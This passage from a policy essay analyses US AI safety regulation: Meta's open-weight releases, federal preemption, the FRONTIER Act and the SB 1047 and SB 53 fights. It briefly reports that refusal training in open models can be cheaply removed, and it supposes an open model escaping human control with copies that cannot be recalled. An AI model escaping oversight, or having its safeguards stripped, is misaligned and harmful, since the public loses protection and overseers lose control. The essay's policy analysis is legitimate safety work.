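Meta's practice moved away from Zuckerberg's essay and then partly back. In July 2025, Zuckerberg's position was closer to those of OpenAI and Google than it had been a year earlier, because he now expected superintelligence to require more care about what to publish (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, and kept it proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns when it declined to release the weights.

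On 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop, and promised to release an open version of Muse Spark. The same day, Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay asking Washington to remove the hurdles that American open models face and opposing restrictions on access to foreign ones (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). In the essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

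Meta announced the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

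Meta now tests a model against risk thresholds before publishing it, and holds back a stronger one partly for security. This weakens its 2024 complaint that nobody knew how to do such tests. Meta also now accepts the idea behind SB 1047's release rule, that some models are too risky to publish. It could still object to a court judging its decisions, but that objection is about enforcement and is unrelated to whether copies of a published model can be switched off.

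### How long the lag lasts, and what a download allows

Open models matter more for safety the closer they come to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

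Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, and the law requires its developer to monitor users. If open models lag four months behind, anyone could download a model with the same ability in May and use it without monitoring. A rule that covers only closed models would then give defenders four months to prepare. That may be enough time to repair some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

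Running such a model privately is also getting easier. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Serving thousands of people still takes far more equipment and skill, but a small group planning an attack wouldn't need to do that.

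The safeguards in a published model are hard to make permanent. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that people with the weights can undo this training at little cost. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that the safeguards on these models are easier to remove than those on closed models. The extra safety training that Meta described therefore does more to protect ordinary users than to stop a determined attacker.

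Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a fairly small model's training data. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Nobody knows yet whether this would hold for the largest models, which can infer more on their own.

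Developers can also test a model on the assumption that its safeguards will fail. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. It judged that even these versions fell short of the level its safety framework treats as high risk. SB 1047 would have required similar testing of modified copies, and OpenAI's example shows that a company can do such tests and still publish.

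### OpenAI's request for an exception

When OpenAI asked for binding federal rules in September 2026, Lehane said that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that open models help with cybersecurity and suit users who need to keep their data local, and that most of them are well short of the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed. OpenAI had signed a public letter in favor of open weights.

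The exception makes sense in a proposal aimed only at the most capable systems, as long as open models are far behind. But the same essay predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. With a lag of four months, open models soon gain the abilities that Lehane wants closed models tested for. He asks for "capability-based" regulation, which would have to cover an open model once it reached the dangerous level.

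The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

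### Where the ten percent comes from

LeCun puts the risk far below ten percent and Zuckerberg has given no estimate, so neither contradicts himself by defending open models. Someone who believes the risk is ten percent has to ask how much of it comes from open models.

Suppose eight of the ten points come from loss of control inside the leading laboratories and one from misuse of open models. A rule that cut this misuse by a tenth would lower the total risk by 0.1 points. If the rule also kept safety researchers from getting models they need, and this raised the risk of losing control by a fiftieth, that would add 0.16 points. An executive with these beliefs could consistently want to exempt open models. But if loss of control accounts for only two points and misuse of open models for six, the same rule would remove 0.6 points of risk from misuse and add 0.04 through lost research. An executive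 who believed this could not reasonably exempt a model that would help people build a biological weapon, since nobody can recall it once it is released.

Even the first executive should exempt open models only while they are less capable than closed ones. An open model with the capabilities that worry the executive in closed models could escape human control in the same way, and its developer could not stop the copies.

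Foreign models reduce the rule's benefit in the second case. If a comparable Chinese model would be available nine times out of ten anyway, the rule saves only 0.06 points, barely more than it loses in research. Anyone who relies on this argument should want an agreement with Beijing on publishing dangerous models, and should also support rules that work whichever model an attacker uses. Lehane endorsed one such bill, California's AB 1864, which would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

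A person may object only that safety rules would leave universities and start-ups with fewer good models to work with. That is an ordinary loss, and it is very unlikely to outweigh a cut in the risk of extinction. By the earlier arithmetic, lowering that risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion in American lives alone. The comparison is closer for smaller disasters. If the misuse would kill one person in a hundred, the same reduction in risk is worth about $34 billion, and serious damage to open research could outweigh it.

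## The argument that only the federal government should set the rules

States wrote most of the American safety laws that AI companies have fought over, and some executives objected mainly to states writing them. They said the federal government, not California, should regulate the most powerful models. An executive can make this argument while believing that the danger is serious and that companies need binding rules, so it is easy to reconcile with a ten percent risk. But the argument depends on the federal government passing a rule.

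Supporters of federal-only rules say that catastrophic risk is a national security matter, that fifty sets of rules would be costly, and that one national standard would protect people better than many local ones.

The national security premise is right about testing. A state agency can't easily find out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, because the federal government has most of the people and classified information needed to judge that. But a state official can check that a company has published a safety plan, or receive an incident report, without a security clearance.

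The cost premise is strongest where state laws contradict each other. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks while limiting the personal information a service may collect or keep for those checks. The main frontier safety laws differ but don't conflict in this way. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours.

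The cost of duplicate audits alone is small compared with the risk. If all fifty states required a separate $2 million audit from each of ten developers every year, the audits would cost $10 billion over ten years. By the earlier arithmetic, they would break even if together they removed 0.003 percent of a ten percent extinction risk. They could still do harm by taking up safety staff's time.

Whether one standard would protect people better depends on what Congress puts in it.

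### OpenAI's case from 2024 to 2026

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Senator Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies were best placed to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would weaken that work by competing with them for scarce experts. It said states should limit themselves to issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centers.

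In its letter, OpenAI said it supported federal regulation and named three bills it had endorsed. One gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, one created shared resources for AI research, and one funded AI education. None would have required developers to take precautions against a catastrophe. OpenAI also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which did require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But a president can cancel an executive order, and Trump canceled this one in January 2025. OpenAI was asking California to defer to a federal law that Congress had not passed and that the three bills would not have created.

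A year later, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom of a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills and proposed a different arrangement. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. The European option has some force because the code explains how to meet duties that are binding in Europe. The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a company could have met its legal duties in California through a voluntary commitment.

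By July 2026 OpenAI's position had changed a lot. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois and described a strategy he called "reverse federalism", in which states would pass closely matching laws until they amounted to a national standard that Congress could then adopt. The shared elements would be published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Federal experts would do the technical testing, and states would stay out of national security decisions.

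This division of labor fits the national security premise much better than the 2024 letter did, because it leaves states the work they can do. Lehane's description of the three existing laws as broadly aligned also weakens the complaint about a patchwork.

The weak point is the last step, when federal law replaces the state laws. OpenAI had published a blueprint for that stage in June, and Khan (2026) went through it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint would require companies to submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan's main worry is that the state laws would be gone before the federal system works. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while the tests, definitions and auditors that the federal system needs may take years to develop.

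### Attempts to override state law without a federal rule

Congress nearly created such a gap in 2025, when Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times op-ed in June, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly and that, without a federal plan, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a national transparency standard that could replace the state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

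The earlier example, in which state rules remove 1 percent of the risk and a federal law would remove 3 percent, supports Amodei's objection. Suppose Congress has an even chance of passing the federal law in time. The average reduction is 1.5 percent if Congress freezes the state laws first, and 2 percent if it leaves them in place until the federal law passes. Freezing them is better only if leaving them in place would cut the chance of a federal law to below 25 percent. Leaving them in place may well raise that chance instead, because companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws have a reason to accept a federal one, and a moratorium removes that reason. Lehane also thinks the state laws should make a federal law easier to pass.

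The White House then tried to override state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states".

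On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute. The order would have removed state duties without replacing them with any federal safety duty on developers.

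One of the main targets was Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May the state replaced it with a lighter law before any court had ruled. Musk could oppose the original act without contradicting his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk of catastrophe, since the act had little to do with that risk.

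### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take away

The federal bill that came closest to exchanging a freeze on state laws for new federal duties began as a discussion draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have frozen for three years state laws on how developers build models. In return, the largest developers would have faced outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The freeze and the new duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

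More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The sponsors narrowed it. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill that followed, according to Capitol Releases.

That bill is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duty:

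| Developer | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

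The evaluator has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable 90-day periods. California's SB 53 contains no comparable power, so a federal law can be stronger than the state laws it replaces.

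Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. "New" could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or duties that states create after the federal law passes. The sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so they expected it to reach existing statutes. The auditing clause also covers any outside approval that a state requires before release, which would prevent states from adopting most forms of pre-deployment approval.

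States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy.

Section 9 has no expiry date, unlike the June draft. It would also apply as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks and rules for licensing evaluators. Agencies often miss such deadlines. This gap is a smaller version of the one Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could close the gap in the bill by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart is in operation.

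The bill would limit federal officials too. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a hearing and court review, but the government could no longer use improvised pressure like the export control threat that held back Mythos.

Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, would use floor preemption, so the federal law would override only less protective state laws. It would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, according to Lau and colleagues. Companies would still face several sets of rules, and someone would have to decide what "more protective" means, for instance when one state requires frequent but narrow audits and another requires thorough ones once a year. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC,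 told the panel Keith covered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and otherwise rely on the ordinary rule that federal law prevails when it directly conflicts with state law.

Someone who fears lock-in should want states to be free to improve on a federal law, or at least want the ban on state rules to expire.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had published only a summary of her rewrite. At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and neither he nor Utah's Doug Fiefia was confident that Congress could pass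 one. The bill will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

### The 600 billion dollar estimate

The most specific figure for the cost of a patchwork of state AI laws comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. In November 2025 he estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue. He reasons that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast points out that the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

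Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of safety rules for frontier models. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, covering AI of every kind, of which 131 became law. A law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework doesn't discourage a dentist from using AI for billing. The estimate might support overriding some state rules on how businesses use AI, but the FRONTIER Act would leave those rules alone.

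Suppose, though, that frontier safety laws did cause the whole loss. Federal taxes take about 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in lost revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in lost output. If each life is valued at $10 million, the laws would have to reduce a 10 percent extinction risk to about 9.9 percent to justify that loss. This is a demanding test, and an executive who accepted all of Wagener's numbers and doubted that the laws did much could consistently oppose them. But this calculation attributes the effect of every AI law in the country to three transparency and audit laws.

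### Who backed a binding federal bill

Executives who object only to state regulation should be willing to name a federal rule they would support. The table lists what companies and their trade groups have backed.

| Who | Federal proposal | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Three named bills on the AI Safety Institute, research and education | No safety duties |
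| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Its own blueprint, and "many" provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft | Tests before release, audits and incident reports, with no power to block |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Its own draft bill | Outside evaluation, and suspension with a judge's approval |
| Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz | Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework and SANDBOX Act | No safety duties, and waivers from existing federal rules |
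| CCIA, March 2026 | The White House framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard |

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* also includes the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association, both of which had written against SB 1047. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by saying that America needed a federal framework and that the broader June draft was a constructive starting point.

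No frontier developer appears to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act by name. Lehane came close in July, a week before the sponsors introduced it, when he wrote that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. Anthropic has gone furthest by writing out the legal duties it was prepared to accept. In its draft, it offers outside tests of the models themselves in exchange for overriding state laws, which don't require such tests.

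A company can reasonably withhold its endorsement while a bill is changing. But a company that supports "a federal framework" without supporting any particular one hasn't committed to anything, and it can keep opposing state laws in the meantime.

### Leading the Future

Campaign spending also indicates what supporters of a national standard want. Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, supports candidates who want a national AI framework that overrides state rules. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, a Republican arm and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

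*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) compiles reports on the network's finances. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million that year. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations aren't proof of OpenAI's policy.

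The network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, including $8 million to defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York in June, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, where he would have worked on federal law. Donors who objected only to states making the rules had no reason to keep him out of the body they say should act. They may have had other objections to him, but the campaign fits opposition to strict rules better than a preference for federal ones. A month after he lost, Lehane praised New York's law as part of the emerging national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the two positions are consistent if the aim throughout is to control who writes the rules.

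In the November general election, 41 of the 48 candidates the network backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Many were in safe seats, and the network did badly in closer contests. Its Republican arm and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost, as did Republicans it supported in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though the count doesn't separate the two industries. Democrats did well across the country, so AI alone doesn't explain the losses.

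Amodei helps fund the opposing network, Public First. The network says it spent more than $63 million, including $15 million for Bores, and ten of its 17 candidates won. One of the winners is Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will be able to write federal law.

In September, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month. Brockman may have changed his mind about regulation, or decided that the money was doing no good.

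### When a federal rule is a real alternative

An executive who believes in a ten percent risk can consistently oppose a state law on the grounds that Washington should act instead, but only while supporting a binding federal rule that protects people at least as well as the state law. The state law should stay in force until the federal rule is working. Amodei's case against the moratorium met this condition, because he wanted a national standard to come before any override of state laws. His company's 2026 draft mostly meets it too. But his doubts about fixed lists of requirements are a reason to let states go beyond the federal law, as Trahan now proposes.

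If California had followed the advice in OpenAI's 2024 letter and Congress had passed all three bills the company named, no statute would have required a developer to guard against catastrophe. That fits poorly with Altman's "lights out" warning of the year before. The company's 2026 position comes much closer to fitting that warning, and would come closer still if OpenAI endorsed a particular bill and asked Congress to keep the state laws until the federal tests exist.

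Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz have not stated a comparable risk, so they can prefer a national standard with few duties without contradicting themselves. An executive who believed in a ten percent risk could not defend the moratorium or the executive order by arguing that only the federal government should set the rules, because both would have removed state rules and left the federal rule to be written later, if at all.

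## Whether opposition fell when bills were changed to meet the objections

California lawmakers rewrote two AI safety bills to answer critics, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. If a company's stated objection was its real one, the company should have opposed the bill less once lawmakers changed it to meet that objection. A company that found a new objection each time probably had another reason.

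The test is fair only if the changes to a bill remove the cause of the objections, and the first changes to SB 1047 did not. An early draft made developers determine that a model was safe before training it. Lawmakers renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In a May 2024 letter on behalf of ten trade groups, published by SIIA (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce called this "a distinction without a difference". The groups were right, because a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before.

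### What the August 2024 amendments changed

Senator Wiener's amendments of 15 August went much further. The table sets the main objections beside the changes that Nathan Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

| Objection | Who raised it | What the amendments did |
|---|---|---|
| The state could seek large penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk |
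| A new state agency would set safety standards | Anthropic, trade groups | Abolished the agency and moved some of its powers to an existing one |
| Developers had to certify safety under penalty of perjury | Anthropic, trade groups | Removed the perjury penalty |
| Nobody could be certain enough that a model was safe | Trade groups | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
| Developers had to describe their tests before training | Anthropic | Moved the duty to just before release |
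| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Meta, trade groups | Limited this to harm that the developer's model caused or materially enabled |
| Cloud companies had to check their customers' identities | Anthropic, trade groups | Nothing |
| The law should punish misuse, not regulate developers | Google, Meta, trade groups | Nothing |
| Washington should make the rules | OpenAI, trade groups | Nothing |

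Many of the trade groups said no amendment could have satisfied them. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups accepted that lawmakers had made the changes in good faith, but wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

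The alert also repeated an objection that the amendments had largely answered. It compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever misuse an engine and are automatically liable if somebody does. By then the bill asked for reasonable care, and developers were not liable for harm that their models had not materially helped to cause. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) similarly reports that Andreessen Horowitz kept saying the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI after Wiener had changed the bill to exempt published models. Lovely is a sharp critic of the industry, but the bill's text supports him on this point.

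Opposition in the legislature grew as the bill became milder. The state Senate passed an earlier version almost unopposed but passed the final one by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office.

### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill, but would if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. With those changes, developers would still have to write and publish a safety plan. The state could punish them for lying about the plan or ignoring it, but would not decide what went into it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help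 a terrorist.

Punishing companies after the harm works badly for the worst disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $20 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it could pay for at most 4 percent. Someone who believes there is a ten percent risk of such a disaster therefore has more reason than most people to want the state to act beforehand. The changes proposed in Anthropic's letter would still have let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk, but that helps only if officials see the danger coming.

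Anthropic defended its approach with a version of the lock-in argument. Its leaders had spent months on the company's own safety plan, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Lovely reports that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues there were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

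On 21 August, six days after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Newsom a letter signed by Amodei. He judged the new bill about halfway between the original and the company's version. He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He dropped or reduced the complaints the amendments had dealt with and repeated the others, including those about the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the customer checks. He also worried that the attorney general could still ask a court to act before any harm, and that the agency's rules for auditors might distract them from safety.

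Anthropic's opposition fell roughly in proportion to the changes, as would be expected if its objections were sincere. But the company never formally endorsed the bill, and its cautious wording made the bill easy for Newsom to reject.

Amodei also answered the argument for leaving regulation to the federal government. He agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but he thought serious misuse could be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time. So far, Congress has not passed such rules.

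### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI took no public position on the bill until mid-August, when it came out in opposition. Its letter to Wiener, dated the same day as Amodei's, asked for no amendments. OpenAI objected to a state making the rules, and no change to a state bill could remove that objection. Its response to the amendments is therefore a poor test of its sincerity, and its record on federal bills is a better one.

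OpenAI also repeated Representative Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere. Lovely points out that the bill covered anyone who did business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters.

Fortune (2024) reported in July that Google and Meta wanted the law to target people who misuse AI rather than its developers. The amendments did not address that objection, but they partly met Meta's other objections. In its June letter, reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Meta complained that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent. Neither company seems to have said in public that the amendments helped. A Reuters report written after Amodei's letter, and carried by ThePrint, still listed both among the companies with concerns.

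Musk, by contrast, wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. He had published no list of objections beforehand, so his support doesn't show that the amendments persuaded him. His support does fit the probability he has given for an AI catastrophe, and the bill would have applied to his own company's largest future models. The bill would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, so he may have had more than one motive.

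### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he rejected several of the industry's arguments. He did not accept that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in national security risks. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and he said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

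His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't used in a risky setting.

A year after vetoing SB 1047 as too narrow, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which was narrower. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He could reasonably reply that a narrow scope does less damage in a law that only requires disclosure, because such a law doesn't force strict standards on harmless uses. But that reply suggests he objected more to what SB 1047 required than to the size of the models it covered.

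### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and its penalties tied to the cost of training. Lawmakers then weakened the new bill further, and the committee said they did so to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
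| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Changes to the definition of who is covered | By the attorney general | By the legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Risk assessments of models used only internally | Disclosed to the public | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included contractors | Excluded contractors |
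| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without any harm | Those count only if they cause harm |

The new penalty is small for the companies it covers. A developer with $500 million a year in revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day, and one with $20 billion takes it in in under half an hour. The penalty applies to each violation, so it could add up, but it is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much by hiding something.

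With the last change in the table, the final text counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. That helps explain why the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, less than a year later, triggered no duty to report.

Anthropic, labor unions and AI safety groups supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, so complying would cost it little. It also warned that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programs.

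SB 53 fell short of what Anthropic had called essential in August 2024. Amodei wrote then that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 penalizes a company that breaks its own plan, but not one that writes a weak plan. Anthropic may have decided after the veto that a weaker law was the best it could get.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 outright, also softened their position on SB 53. They thanked Wiener for the improvements and said they would drop their opposition if lawmakers made further changes. They still thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also called quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments unnecessary and worried that hackers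 or foreign governments might obtain them.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association remained opposed, though the committee did not print their reasons. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Its list of opponents does not name any frontier developer. OpenAI had instead asked Newsom that August to accept its European and federal commitments as compliance with state law. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that inconsistent state rules would benefit Chinese companies because they were unlikely to obey them. That argument has little force against a duty to publish documents.

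AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a summary of a press interview, includes Meta among the bill's supporters. Meta is not on the committee's list of supporters, so its backing was probably informal. Even informal backing would be a clear change from its opposition to SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill that December. Leading the Future still campaigned against the bill's author, Alex Bores.

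### Pairs of reasons that conflict

Transparency rules would produce evidence about danger, so an opponent who asks for such evidence can't easily reject them. Trade groups have come closest to doing both. In August 2024 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress signed the NetChoice letter, which called the harms that SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical". A year later both opposed SB 53, a transparency bill. The Consumer Technology Association, which had told Newsom that the science of measuring AI risks was in its infancy, also opposed SB 53.

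The groups could answer that they don't believe in the danger and so see no need to look for it. An executive who puts the risk at ten percent can't give that answer, but no AI executive seems to have made both arguments in public. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, came close but avoided the conflict between them. They said that SB 1047 lacked an evidentiary basis, but they welcomed its public reporting requirements and said they would support its whistleblower protections.

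Nobody seems to have contradicted himself by claiming that a rule would both entrench and cripple the same company. LeCun, then at Meta, asked whether SB 1047 would end California's technology industry, but he also said "Meta will be fine" and that start-ups would die. Rob Sherman of Meta warned that the bill would leave the market with a handful of models because developers would stop publishing theirs, which means closed companies would gain and open ones would lose. Lofgren and Eshoo predicted both harm to the development of highly capable AI in California and continued dominance by large companies. Both could happen if development became more closed or moved elsewhere.

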